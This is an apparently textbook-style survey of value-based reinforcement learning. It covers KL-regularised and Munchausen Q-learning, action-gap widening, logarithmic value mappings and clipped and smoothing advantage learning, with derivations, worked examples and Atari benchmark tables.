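Several successful deep agents, among them Trust Region Policy Optimization, also limit how far each new policy may move from the last. Adding a KL penalty of this kind is called KL regularisation. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, showed that it averages past action values. Suppose the new policy maximises its expected action value minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from the old policy. The solution multiplies the old probabilities by $\exp(Q_k/\lambda)$. If the first policy was uniform, repeating this step gives

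$$\pi_{k+1}(a|x) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a|x)\,e^{Q_k(x,a)/\lambda} \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\frac1\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{k}Q_j(x,a)\Big)$$

The policy ranks actions by the sum of all the estimates so far, so one bad estimate out of a hundred contributes only a hundredth of the total. In value iteration, the choice of action depends only on the latest estimate.

Vieillard and colleagues applied the penalty both when choosing the policy and when computing the values, and obtained the bound

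$$\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_k}\|_\infty \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\varepsilon_j\Big\|_\infty + \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{v_{\max}}{k}$$

where $v_{\max}$ bounds the size of the penalised values. The average error now has a factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The factor in the 2010 bound is 19,800. NeurIPS's meta-review (2020) called the linear dependence on the horizon a significant result, because many earlier analyses under similar assumptions had found a quadratic one. The second term shrinks only like $1/k$, more slowly than the $\gamma^k$ of value iteration.

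Many agents also add a bonus for entropy, $-\sum_a\pi(a|x)\ln\pi(a|x)$, which is largest when the policy gives every action equal probability. If the entropy bonus has weight $\tau$ and the KL penalty has weight $\lambda$, the plain average becomes a moving average in which the weight of each past estimate is multiplied by $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$ at each update. Independent errors then no longer cancel completely, and the quadratic dependence on the horizon returns. The entropy bonus alone gave no better bound than value iteration.

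The proofs assume that the agent computes each new policy exactly. Doing this with neural networks would require keeping every network the agent ever trained, because each exact policy depends on the one before it. A separate policy network only approximates the exact solution, which adds errors. Vieillard and colleagues ran parameter sweeps of several approximate versions on Cartpole, with ten runs per setting, and on the Atari game Asterix, with three. A wide range of settings beat DQN, and medium to large KL penalties usually did best, though very large ones sometimes hurt performance. Fitting a policy network to the exact solution scored best on both tasks by a small margin, but it was more sensitive to its settings than training the policy network directly on the penalised objective.

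### The Munchausen target

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020), in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to apply the KL penalty without storing the old policy. They first changed DQN so that it has a softmax policy, $\pi(a|x) \propto \exp(Q^-(x,a)/\tau)$, where $Q^-$ is the target network and $\tau$ is called the temperature. They then added one term to the reward, a multiple of the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the action taken:

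$$r + \alpha\tau\ln\pi(a|x) + \gamma\sum_b\pi(b|x')\,\big[Q^-(x',b) - \tau\ln\pi(b|x')\big]$$

The last part is the softened value of the next state, including the entropy bonus. The second term, which is new, is close to zero for actions whose probability under the policy is near one and very negative for those whose probability is near zero. The agent thus uses its own current policy as a training signal, which is why Vieillard and colleagues named the method after Baron Munchausen, who claims to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

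Writing out the logarithm of the softmax shows the connection with advantage learning:

$$\tau\ln\pi(a|x) = Q^-(x,a) - \tau\ln\sum_b e^{Q^-(x,b)/\tau}$$

As $\tau$ goes to zero, the second term on the right approaches $\max_b Q^-(x,b)$, because the largest value dominates the sum. The Munchausen term then becomes $-\alpha[V(x) - Q(x,a)]$, the advantage-learning correction.

At a temperature of $\tau = 0.03$, two actions with values of 1.00 and 0.90 have probabilities of 96.6% and 3.4%. Multiplying the logarithms of these probabilities by $\tau$ gives corrections of −0.001 and −0.101, compared with 0 and −0.1 in advantage learning. With values of 1.00 and 0.99, the corrections are −0.016 and −0.026 instead of 0 and −0.01. The Munchausen term lowers the targets of both actions when they are nearly tied, but the difference between the two corrections always equals the difference between the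 values. The recursion for $d$ in the one-state problem and the noise averaging are therefore unchanged.

The logarithm has no lower limit, which can cause numerical trouble when the policy is nearly certain, so Vieillard and colleagues cut off $\tau\ln\pi$ at −1. The cut-off also limits how far gaps can widen. In the one-state problem with $\alpha = 0.9$, a true gap of 0.05 still grows tenfold to about 0.5. A true gap of 0.5 would grow to 5 under advantage learning, but it grows only to about 1.4 with the cut-off because the correction can add at most 0.9.

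### The hidden KL penalty and the size of the gap

Let $Q'_k = Q_k - \alpha\tau\ln\pi_k$. A softmax policy at temperature $\tau$ maximises the expected value of $Q_k$ plus $\tau$ times the entropy. When we substitute $Q'_k$ and collect the logarithms, the same policy turns out to maximise

$$\sum_a\pi(a|x)\,Q'_k(x,a) \;-\; \alpha\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\tau\,\mathrm{H}(\pi)$$

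where $\mathrm{H}$ is the entropy. The value updates change in the same way. Munchausen learning is thus KL regularisation with weight $\alpha\tau$ and an entropy bonus with weight $(1-\alpha)\tau$. The agent never has to compute the KL divergence, because $Q_k$ already contains the old policy's logarithm. Its new policy is just a softmax of the network's outputs, which it can calculate exactly, so the assumption that failed for the earlier deep agents now holds.

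Vieillard and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.03$, which give the KL penalty a weight of 0.027 and the entropy bonus a weight of 0.003. The small entropy weight keeps the bias low. With 18 actions and a discount of 0.99, the optimal values of the softened problem differ from $Q^*$ by at most 0.9. This bound would be 8.7 if the entropy weight were 0.03.

The bound they highlight, with a plain average of errors and the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$, requires $\alpha = 1$. The agent in the experiments used 0.9, for which *Leverage the Average* gives only a bound with a moving average of errors and the quadratic factor. The theory also does not determine how large the errors are or whether they cancel. In a deep agent, $\varepsilon_k$ is the difference between the target network's actual values and the ideal update. Some of this difference is misfit that may persist from one target network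 to the next, and averaging does not reduce that part.

The hidden penalty also determines how far the gaps widen. Once the policy stops changing, the KL divergence is zero, and $Q'$ is the optimal solution of the problem with the entropy bonus. Let its gap between two actions be $\delta$. The policy is a softmax of $Q'$ at temperature $(1-\alpha)\tau$, so the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by $\delta/((1-\alpha)\tau)$. Since $Q = Q' + \alpha\tau\ln\pi$, the gap in $Q$ is

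$$\delta + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\delta = \frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$$

The gap theorem in the Munchausen paper gives the factor as $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, which is 19 at $\alpha = 0.9$, instead of $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 10. This appears to be a mistake, because the derivation above follows from the paper's own equivalence result, and Kozuno and colleagues had proved the second factor in 2017. The theorem also leaves out the cut-off at −1, so it doesn't describe how far large gaps widen in the agent that played Atari.

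### Results on 60 Atari games

Vieillard and colleagues trained Munchausen-DQN on 60 games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions and three runs per game. They reported the average score over the last 100 training episodes, as Machado and colleagues recommend. They tuned $\alpha$, $\tau$ and the cut-off on a few games and used the same values for the rest. The agents explored with the same ε-greedy rule as DQN, so the gains do not come from sampling actions from the softmax policy.

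They also added the Munchausen term to IQN, a distributional agent. The other baselines were C51 (an earlier distributional agent) and the simplified version of Rainbow from the *Dopamine* framework.

| Agent | Mean human-normalised score | Median | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 71% | 23 |
| C51 | 339% | 111% | 33 |
| Munchausen-DQN | 340% | 124% | 37 |
| Rainbow | 414% | 150% | 43 |
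| IQN | 441% | 139% | 41 |
| Munchausen-IQN | 563% | 165% | 43 |

Munchausen-DQN did better than DQN on 53 of the 60 games. The median improvement was 45% and the mean was 725%, so a few games with enormous gains must have raised the mean. Vieillard and colleagues believed it was the first non-distributional agent to beat a distributional one. But its mean score is only one point higher than C51's, and three runs per game are too few to rank agents this close.

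Munchausen-IQN did better than IQN on 40 games, with a median improvement of 8.7% and a mean of 31%. This is a better estimate of the Munchausen term's contribution than the comparison with DQN, because the two agents shared their other settings. Munchausen-DQN also used the Adam optimiser, while the DQN baseline used RMSProp.

### Ablations against plain advantage learning

Vieillard and colleagues separated the effects of the changes by testing DQN with Adam, DQN with Adam and a softmax policy, and advantage learning with Adam at $\alpha = 0.9$. Changing the optimiser alone improved DQN greatly and made it competitive with C51. Adding the softmax policy with its entropy bonus, at a temperature of either 0.03 or 0.003, did no better than DQN with Adam. Advantage learning did better than both of these DQN variants, and Munchausen-DQN had the highest mean and median scores of all.

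Much of the 45% improvement over DQN may therefore come from the optimiser. The remaining pattern agrees with Kozuno's analysis, in which smoothing alone is not enough and combining it with a gap-widening term works best. Noise averaging alone cannot explain why Munchausen-DQN beat advantage learning, because both average past differences with the same weights unless the cut-off applies.

To measure the action gaps, Vieillard and colleagues ran the trained agents for ten episodes each on Asterix and recorded the difference between the two highest action-value estimates at every step.

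| Agent on Asterix | Action gaps | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with Adam | smallest | 15,000 |
| Munchausen-DQN | wider | 20,000 |
| Advantage learning | widest, less stable | 13,000 |

The agent with the widest gaps had the lowest score. In the 2016 experiments, advantage learning had roughly doubled DQN's score on the same game, but that baseline used the older optimiser, so the benefit of advantage learning depends on the baseline. Vieillard and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from one game. They suggest that the evenness of the gap across states may matter more than its size, an idea from 2019 that the next section examines.

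None of these Atari experiments measured the errors $\varepsilon_k$ or tested whether they cancel over updates. The direct evidence for cancellation comes from small problems. *Leverage the Average*, for example, generated random decision problems and drew one new transition for each state and action at every update. Value iteration never settled on the optimal policy, while the version with a KL penalty converged towards it. Larger penalties made learning slower but somewhat steadier.

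### Later use

Strong value-based agents have continued to use the Munchausen term. *Beyond The Rainbow*, the 2024 agent from the previous section, includes it alongside IQN's distributional estimates and a larger network. The agent's overall score reflects all of these components, so the 8.7% median gain over IQN remains a better guide to how much the Munchausen term adds.

The KL and entropy penalties behind the method have also spread beyond agents that choose among a few discrete actions. *Mirror Descent Actor Critic* (2025) cites Munchausen learning's empirical success on discrete actions and combines both penalties in an agent with a separate policy network. It bounds the advantage-learning terms, as the 2020 agent did with its cut-off at −1.

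## Does the size of the gap matter, or its variation between states? The challenge of 2019

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that very large differences in gap size between states are a bigger problem than the small gaps that gap-widening rules are meant to fix. They reached this view by asking a question about the discount factor $\gamma$.

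In many tasks the aim is an undiscounted total, such as the score in a game with a time limit, and the designer can pick whichever $\gamma$ gives the best score, which can be a low one. In one example from the 2019 paper, an agent has 12 steps to collect two objects. With a high $\gamma$ it goes for the large one first and runs out of time, while with a low $\gamma$ it takes the small one first and gets both. One referee found this example contrived (NeurIPS, 2019). Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a separate reason to use a low $\gamma$. For several learning methods, lowering $\gamma$ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term to the loss, which can help when data are scarce.

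In practice, though, agents with function approximators tend to fail at low $\gamma$ when rewards are far apart.

### The chain experiments

The test problem is a row of 50 states with an exit at each end. The left exit gives a positive reward, the right exit a negative one, and all other steps give no reward. The agent chooses left or right and with a fixed probability moves the opposite way. Always choosing left is optimal at every $\gamma$. Van Seijen and colleagues scored a policy 1 if it chose left in all 50 states and 0 otherwise.

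Each weight in the value function covered a block of neighbouring states, a "tile" of width 1, 2, 3 or 5. Width 1 is an ordinary table. The overlapping tiles could represent any value function exactly, so any failure had to come from the learning process. To remove the effect of exploration, each sweep updated every action in every state, with a learning rate of 0.001. The experiment recorded the average score over the first 10,000 sweeps and again between sweeps 100,000 and 110,000.

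The table learned the right policy at every $\gamma$. With wider tiles, the final score dropped sharply once $\gamma$ fell below a threshold, which rose with tile width.

Action gaps could explain this pattern in two ways. Lower discounts shrink both the gaps and the relative gaps, defined here as the gap divided by the largest action value in the state. Van Seijen and colleagues tested each explanation with a modified chain.

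- **Small gaps.** They multiplied the rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger. If small gaps were the cause, the threshold should have fallen.
- **Small relative gaps.** They raised every action value by 100 and left the gaps alone, by adding a reward of $100(1-\gamma)$ to each ordinary step and 100 to each exit. If small relative gaps were the cause, the results should have got worse.

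Neither change made a significant difference, and they rejected both explanations.

### What the two tests rule out

The first test was almost bound to come out as it did. If the weights start at zero, the weights in the rescaled run are trivially 100 times those in the original. Whenever this relation holds, the estimates, targets, errors and next weight changes are also 100 times larger, so the relation still holds after the update. The greedy actions are therefore identical throughout. Van Seijen and colleagues note later in the paper that scaling the values does not affect most tabular and linear methods. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, had made the same observation about exact updates, where multiplying the values by a constant is the same as multiplying the rewards.

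The test shows that the absolute size of a gap doesn't matter by itself. It leaves open whether the size of the gap *relative to the errors* matters, and Farahmand's theorem and the half-gap rule are both about that ratio.

The second test is more informative, but its result does not carry over to agents that gather their own data. In *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), Q-learning agents decided which jobs to accept in a queue. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all the rewards substantially changed how fast they learned, even though it does not change which policy is best. DQN was sensitive to the same change in a game of catching falling fruit. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward removed the problem. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it also cut the typical learned value in the queuing task from 268 to 0.42.

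The difference probably arises because the sweeps on the chain update both actions in a state equally often. Their value estimates therefore take in the common offset of 100 at the same pace, and it mostly cancels when the agent compares them. An agent that picks its own actions updates some far more often than others, so the offset makes the rarely updated actions look worse than they are.

### Gaps that differ by orders of magnitude

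The alternative explanation was that low discount factors make gaps very uneven across states. To measure this, van Seijen and colleagues defined the action-gap deviation $\kappa$, the standard deviation of $\log_{10} g(x)$ over all states $x$ with a non-zero gap $g(x)$. A $\kappa$ of 1 means that gaps typically differ from their geometric mean by a factor of about ten.

A simplified chain shows how $\kappa$ depends on $\gamma$. Suppose moves never fail, the left exit pays 1 and the right exit pays nothing. From a state $n$ steps from the reward, going left is worth $\gamma^{n-1}$. Going right wastes two steps, so it is worth $\gamma^{n+1}$, except in the last state, where it leads out of the chain and is worth 0. The gap is therefore

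$$g(n) = \gamma^{n-1}(1-\gamma^2) \quad\text{for } n \le 49, \qquad g(50) = \gamma^{49}$$

| Steps to the reward | Gap at γ = 0.99 | Gap at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.0015 |
| 25 | 0.016 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 49 | 0.012 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 50 | 0.61 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 49 gaps lie within a factor of 1.6 of each other, and $\kappa$ is about 0.2, mostly because of the last state. With a discount factor of 0.5, $\kappa$ is about 4.3, even though the gaps near the reward are much larger than they are at 0.99.

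Suppose training has reduced the error to 0.001 in every state. The half-gap rule then guarantees the right choice everywhere at $\gamma = 0.99$, but only in the nine states nearest the reward at $\gamma = 0.5$.

Doing better in the other 41 would barely reduce the squared error. If one weight has to serve two states with true values of 1 and 0.5, least squares sets it to 0.75, with an error of 0.25 in both, whatever the gaps are. An error as large as the gap at 25 steps adds about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to the loss, whereas an error of 0.001 anywhere adds 10⁻⁶. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) similarly points out that squared error heavily emphasises the states with the largest errors. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that training therefore drives the error towards a similar size in all states, whereas a chain with a low $\gamma$ needs errors many orders of magnitude smaller far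 from the reward than close to it. They offer this only as a possible explanation that needs more experiments.

The table succeeds because its errors are nearly the same for both actions. Its estimates start at zero, and value spreads outwards from the reward one state per sweep, with the left neighbour's value always at least as high as the right neighbour's. The left action therefore has the higher estimate as soon as any value reaches a state, long before either estimate is accurate. Wider tiles break this pattern because an update near the reward also changes the estimates of states farther out, by much more than the action gaps there.

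### Logarithmic Q-learning

If uneven gaps are the problem, the remedy is to learn in a space where they are even. Pohlen and colleagues had already trained networks on transformed values, using a function close to a square root. Their aim was to shrink large values so that DQN could learn from raw game scores instead of clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. Van Seijen and colleagues used a logarithm instead, which also magnifies small values:

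$$f(x) = c\,\ln(x + \gamma^k) + d$$

The agent stores $\tilde Q = f(Q)$ and recovers $Q$ with the inverse function. The constants $c$ and $d$ scale and shift the stored values. The term $\gamma^k$ keeps the logarithm finite at zero. It is also roughly the smallest value the agent can distinguish from zero, which is the value of a reward of 1 about $k$ steps away.

In the simplified chain with $c=1$, the stored gap is close to $\ln(\gamma^{n-1}/\gamma^{n+1}) = -2\ln\gamma$, which does not depend on $n$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ and $k = 50$, all 50 stored gaps lie between 0.9 and 1.4. If $k$ is too large, the gaps become uneven again. At $k = 200$, the stored gap in the last state is about 105, because the worthless right exit has a very negative stored value.

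**Random outcomes.** The average of logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, so naive averaging in the new space undervalues risky actions. Suppose a risky action leads to a value of 1 or 0.01 with equal probability, and a safe action is always worth 0.2. The risky action is worth 0.505 on average, but averaging the logarithms gives 0.1, and the agent picks the safe one. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore use two step sizes. With $U$ as the ordinary Q-learning target, the update is

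$$\hat U = Q + \beta_{\text{reg}}\,(U - Q), \qquad \tilde Q \leftarrow \tilde Q + \beta_{\log}\,\big(f(\hat U) - \tilde Q\big)$$

The first step averages over random outcomes in ordinary space, and the second averages across states in logarithmic space. When $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ is small, $\hat U$ stays close to $Q$, and the logarithm is nearly linear over such a short range, so it introduces little bias. At $\beta_{\text{reg}} = 0.1$, the estimate for the risky action settles at about 0.48, which is close enough to rank it first.

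Negative rewards can make values negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Adding a constant to make every value positive doesn't work, because the logarithm is almost linear around 1, so small gaps stay small. The agent therefore learns two functions, one for the positive rewards and one for the size of the negative rewards, each in its own logarithmic space. It converts both back, subtracts the second from the first, and uses the difference to choose actions. It computes the targets for both functions using the same next action, the one with the largest difference.

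On the full chain, this evened out the gaps of the positive function at every $\gamma$ but not those of the negative one. Van Seijen and colleagues argue that the negative function's uneven gaps matter less, because a distant reward can be worth a long trip, while avoiding a penalty is usually a short-term matter.

In the tabular case, the method converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ goes to zero and if the product $\beta_{\log}\beta_{\text{reg}}$ stays between 0 and 1 and meets the same conditions as the learning rate in Q-learning.

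### Results on the chain and on Atari

On the original chain, van Seijen and colleagues used $k = 200$, $\beta_{\text{reg}} = 0.1$ and $\beta_{\log} = 0.01$, so that $\beta_{\text{reg}}\beta_{\log}$ equals the earlier learning rate. Logarithmic Q-learning performed well at all discount factors, including those where ordinary Q-learning with wide tiles had failed.

LogDQN applies the method to DQN by doubling the output layer, so that the network gives a positive and a negative value for each action. In a search over six Atari games with $\gamma$ between 0.84 and 0.99, LogDQN did best at 0.96 and DQN at 0.99, which correspond to planning horizons of about 25 and 100 steps. Van Seijen and colleagues then compared the two agents on 55 games with sticky actions. LogDQN did better overall, but one NeurIPS referee judged it only marginally better on most games and added that almost everything beats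 plain DQN. Another asked for a comparison with a dueling network, which also adds outputs to DQN.

The Atari results are weak evidence for or against the hypothesis. Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that a discount better suited to the true objective was not the only cause of the gain at 0.96. Discounts of 0.1 and 0.5, where the method should have had its greatest advantage, gave no improvement on the six games. They thought DQN's other settings might be wrong for such low values. For lack of time, they had also reused settings tuned on an earlier version without the second step size. They computed $\kappa$ only for the chain, so nobody knows whether LogDQN made the gaps more even in any game.

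### Other mappings

*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) generalises the method to any mapping that is strictly increasing or decreasing, is convex or concave, and has a slope between two positive bounds. It also allows any number of reward channels, each with its own mapping, as long as a weighted sum of the channels gives back the original reward.

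Their convergence theorem drops the requirement that $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ goes to zero, which would justify the constant value that LogDQN uses. Dropping it appears to be a mistake. In the example of the risky action, a constant $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ of 0.1 leaves the estimate at 0.48 instead of 0.505, however slowly $\beta_{\log}$ shrinks. The proof correctly shows that the error from the mapping is at most a constant times the size of the update, but then treats it as smaller by a further factor of $\beta_{\log}\beta_{\text{reg}}$. In practice, a small constant $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ causes only a small bias.

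Their more useful finding is that the logarithm shrinks the differences between returns in games with frequent rewards, such as Skiing, which gives a reward at every step. Returns in these games are large, and the logarithm is nearly flat for large values, so the difference between returns of 19 and 20 shrinks to 0.05. Their agent LogLinDQN uses the logarithm for values up to about 1 and a straight line above that. With the same settings as LogDQN and three runs on each of 55 games, it improved on the worse of DQN and LogDQN in a large set of games and was competitive with the better one. Its mean score was competitive with Rainbow's.

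This fits the idea that uneven gaps do harm, because taking logarithms makes the stored gaps uneven when all gaps are about 1 but returns range from 2 to 20. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the logarithm made these gaps smaller than the errors.

### Other losses

Another response to the same diagnosis is to replace the squared error. The log-loss, which classifiers use to fit probabilities, can also fit values between 0 and 1. In the simplified chain at $\gamma = 0.5$, the penalty for giving the left action the right action's value depends on the loss as follows.

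| Steps to the reward | Squared error | Log-loss (above its minimum) | Squared error after the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 |

The log-loss lies in between. It penalises errors on small values much more than squared error does, though the penalty still fades with distance.

*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument against squared error. The loss in performance is at most the sum of two mean absolute errors, one for the action the agent picks and one for the best action. The root-mean-square error gives a looser bound because a few large errors in rare states inflate it. The paper also shows that when the best policy earns almost the maximum possible reward, minimizing the log-loss can reduce the mean absolute error to order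 $1/n$ from $n$ samples, in problems where minimizing squared error leaves it at order $1/\sqrt n$. In the one experiment, balancing an inverted pendulum with linear features, the log-loss also led to better policies. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise found that squared error cannot take advantage of small costs or little randomness, while other losses can.

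The same change also works in large networks. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) trained networks to output probabilities over a row of possible values, using cross-entropy, the many-category form of the log-loss. This improved performance by about 30% when large networks learned single Atari games and by 1.8 to 2.1 times when one network learned many games. Their diagnostic experiments suggest that the main reason is robustness to noisy and shifting targets. They did not test whether uneven gaps played a part, so these gains are not evidence for the 2019 hypothesis.

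### What remains of the case for wider gaps

Unlike rescaling the rewards, a gap-increasing rule can improve the ratio of gap to error by averaging out random errors. The failure of the first test is therefore not evidence against the operators of Bellemare and colleagues. *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* still justifies its wider gaps as protection against errors.

The chain shows a limit of those operators. Advantage learning divides every gap by the same $1-\alpha$, so it doesn't change $\kappa$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the gaps span 15 orders of magnitude, and advantage learning with $\alpha = 0.9$ widens each of them only tenfold. With errors still at 0.001, that would extend the region where the right choice is guaranteed from the nearest 9 states to the nearest 12. Guaranteeing it in all 50 states would still require a $\gamma$ of about 0.86, compared with about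 0.91 without advantage learning.

But $\kappa$ alone cannot explain when Q-learning fails either. When time steps get shorter, all gaps shrink together and $\kappa$ hardly changes, yet Q-learning fails. The choice of action in a state depends on the ratio of gap to error in that state. Uneven gaps are harmful when the errors are similar in size everywhere, because no single level of accuracy then suits all states. Logarithmic Q-learning evens out the gaps by enlarging the smallest ones relative to the errors, so its success on the chain does not show whether the size of the gaps or their variation matters.

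How much the tiny gaps matter also depends on the objective. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent that turns right in the last state of the simplified chain loses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in discounted value. This is near-perfect play as measured by any bound on discounted loss, but the agent loses the entire undiscounted reward.

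## When the gap is widened in favour of the wrong action

Gap-increasing rules lower the estimated value of every action that the agent currently ranks below the greedy one. If errors have ranked a wrong action first, these rules also lower the estimate for the best action, which slows its recovery. The 2016 theorem does not bound how long that recovery takes.

### Three updates instead of one

Suppose a state has no future reward and two actions worth 1.0 and 0.9, and the current estimates are 0.6 and 0.9. The Bellman update raises the better action's estimate to 1.0. Advantage learning with $\alpha = 0.9$ also subtracts 0.9 times the 0.3 gap between the two current estimates, so the new value is only 0.73.

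| Update | Better action, Bellman | Better action, advantage learning | Worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

As in the earlier example with two rewards, each update changes the shortfall from $D$ to $\alpha D - g$, where $g$ is the true gap. The better action is back in front after $k$ updates once

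$$k > \frac{\ln\big(1 + (1-\alpha)D/g\big)}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

With a true gap of 0.01, making up the same shortfall of 0.3 takes 14 updates. Until then the state's value also stays too low, which lowers the targets for earlier states. An agent that gathers its own data may take much longer, because it learns about the better action only by trying it. With two actions and an ε of 0.01, that happens about once in 200 visits to the state.

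The cut-off in Munchausen-DQN helps against very large mistaken shortfalls, but it makes almost no difference here, because the shortfall is only 0.3.

### Clipped advantage learning

Two papers from one group at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics proposed different repairs in 2022. Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, penalise only those actions whose values are already close to the greedy one:

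$$T_{\text{clip}}Q(x,a) = TQ(x,a) - \alpha\,\big[V(x)-Q(x,a)\big]\;\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{Q(x,a)-Q_l}{V(x)-Q_l}\ge c\right]$$

Here $Q_l$ is a lower bound on the action values and $c$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. An action far below the greedy one gets the plain Bellman update. If the action is bad, its gap is already wide enough, and if it is the best action, its value can recover without being slowed by the penalty. In the example, with $Q_l = 0$ and $c = 0.8$, the ratio is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, which is below $c$, so there is no penalty and the better action recovers in one update.

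The penalty is always either zero or the full advantage-learning penalty, so the operator meets the 2016 conditions for preserving optimality and widening gaps. Zhang and colleagues also proved that its final gaps lie between those of the Bellman operator and advantage learning. They can be as narrow as the Bellman gaps. In the example, once the better action's value is 1.0, the other's drops from 0.9 to 0.81 and then to 0.73, which is below the threshold, and jumps back to 0.9, so the gap keeps returning to 0.1. A network that moves only part of the way to each target would probably hover near the threshold instead, with a gap of about $(1-c)(V-Q_l) = 0.2$.

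Whether an action is exempt from the penalty depends on the size of the values as well as the gaps. If the greedy action has a value of 100 and $Q_l = 0$, a threshold of 0.8 exempts only actions that are more than 20 behind. If errors put the truly best action 5 behind, it still gets the full penalty.

Their loss bound is for plain advantage learning without errors in the updates:

$$\|V^*-V^{\pi_{K+1}}\|_\infty \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big[2\gamma^K V_{\max} + \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^{K-k-1}\|\Delta_k\|_\infty\Big]$$

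$V_{\max}$ bounds the size of the values, and $\Delta_k(x)$ is the amount by which the optimal action's estimate falls below the greedy action's after $k$ updates. The first term is the same as for value iteration. The second is zero only if the optimal action has always had the highest estimate. For the clipped rule, the same proof leaves only the shortfalls that pass the threshold, each at most $(1-c)(V_k-Q_l)$.

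A larger upper bound does not prove that advantage learning loses more. The bound also ignores random errors, so it cannot reflect the benefit of averaging them. It applies to a policy that looks one step ahead with a perfect model, and in the two-action example such a policy would choose correctly from the start.

Better evidence comes from a chain of 11 states in which each move goes opposite to the chosen direction with probability 0.3. The reward per step is 1 in the right half, −1 in most of the left half, and 3 at the left end, so the best policy always moves left. All estimates start at zero, and early updates favour going right. The results below use $\gamma = \alpha = 0.99$ and $c = 0.9$.

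| Operator | Updates until the policy is optimal | Mean gap after 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman | 78 | 1.65 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |
| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |

Because the best action is known here, this test directly supports the diagnosis. However, the theory of averaged errors already predicts slow learning at an $\alpha$ of 0.99, and the slowdown should be milder at the usual 0.9.

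### Smoothing advantage learning

Gan, Zhang and Tan (2022), in *Smoothing Advantage Learning*, keep the penalty for every action but move only part of the way to the Bellman update:

$$T_{\text{SAL}}Q(x,a) = (1-\omega)\,Q(x,a) + \omega\,TQ(x,a) - \alpha\,\big[V(x)-Q(x,a)\big]$$

Setting $\omega = 1$ gives advantage learning. The values provably converge if $0 \le \alpha < \omega < 2/(1+\gamma)$, with the state values converging to $V^*$ and the actions keeping their order. Each action's shortfall from the best action becomes $\omega/(\omega-\alpha)$ times as large, which is a factor of 3 when $\omega = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$.

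This rule does not help a wrongly ranked action recover faster. In the example, each update now changes the shortfall $D$ to $(1-\omega+\alpha)D - \omega g$, which is $0.9D - 0.03$ at these settings, so the better action needs seven updates to regain the higher value. Any benefit has to come from smaller errors, which occur because state values change more slowly and a single bad target moves them less.

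If each Bellman update has an error $\varepsilon_j$, the bound on the loss is

$$\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_k}\|_\infty \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)A_{k+1}}\Big[V_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\xi^i\lambda^{k-i} + \omega\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\xi^i\,\Big\|\sum_{j=0}^{k-1-i}\lambda^{k-1-i-j}\varepsilon_j\Big\|_\infty\Big]$$

where $\lambda = 1-\omega+\alpha$, $\xi = |1-\omega|+\omega\gamma$ and $A_k = 1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{k-1}$. The first sum is the influence of the starting table. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and the settings above, it takes about 780 updates to shrink tenfold, compared with 240 for advantage learning at $\alpha = 0.9$.

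The second sum is the accumulated error. Gan and colleagues proved that for errors of a fixed maximum size and $\omega$ below 1, its worst case is never larger than that of advantage learning with the same $\alpha$. The guaranteed improvement comes from smaller steps, which let errors build up more slowly. It is temporary because the two worst cases become equal in the long run, since $\omega/(1-\xi) = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

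### Results in games

Both papers used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with five runs per game. Zhang and colleagues also used Pixelcopter, a flying game. They set $\alpha$ to 0.9 throughout and $c$ to 0.8 on MinAtar.

| Improvement over DQN | Advantage learning | Clipped | Munchausen-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | −2% | 7% | 12% |
| Breakout | −5% | 92% | 63% |
| Freeway | 3% | 2% | 2% |
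| Seaquest | 63% | 100% | 137% |
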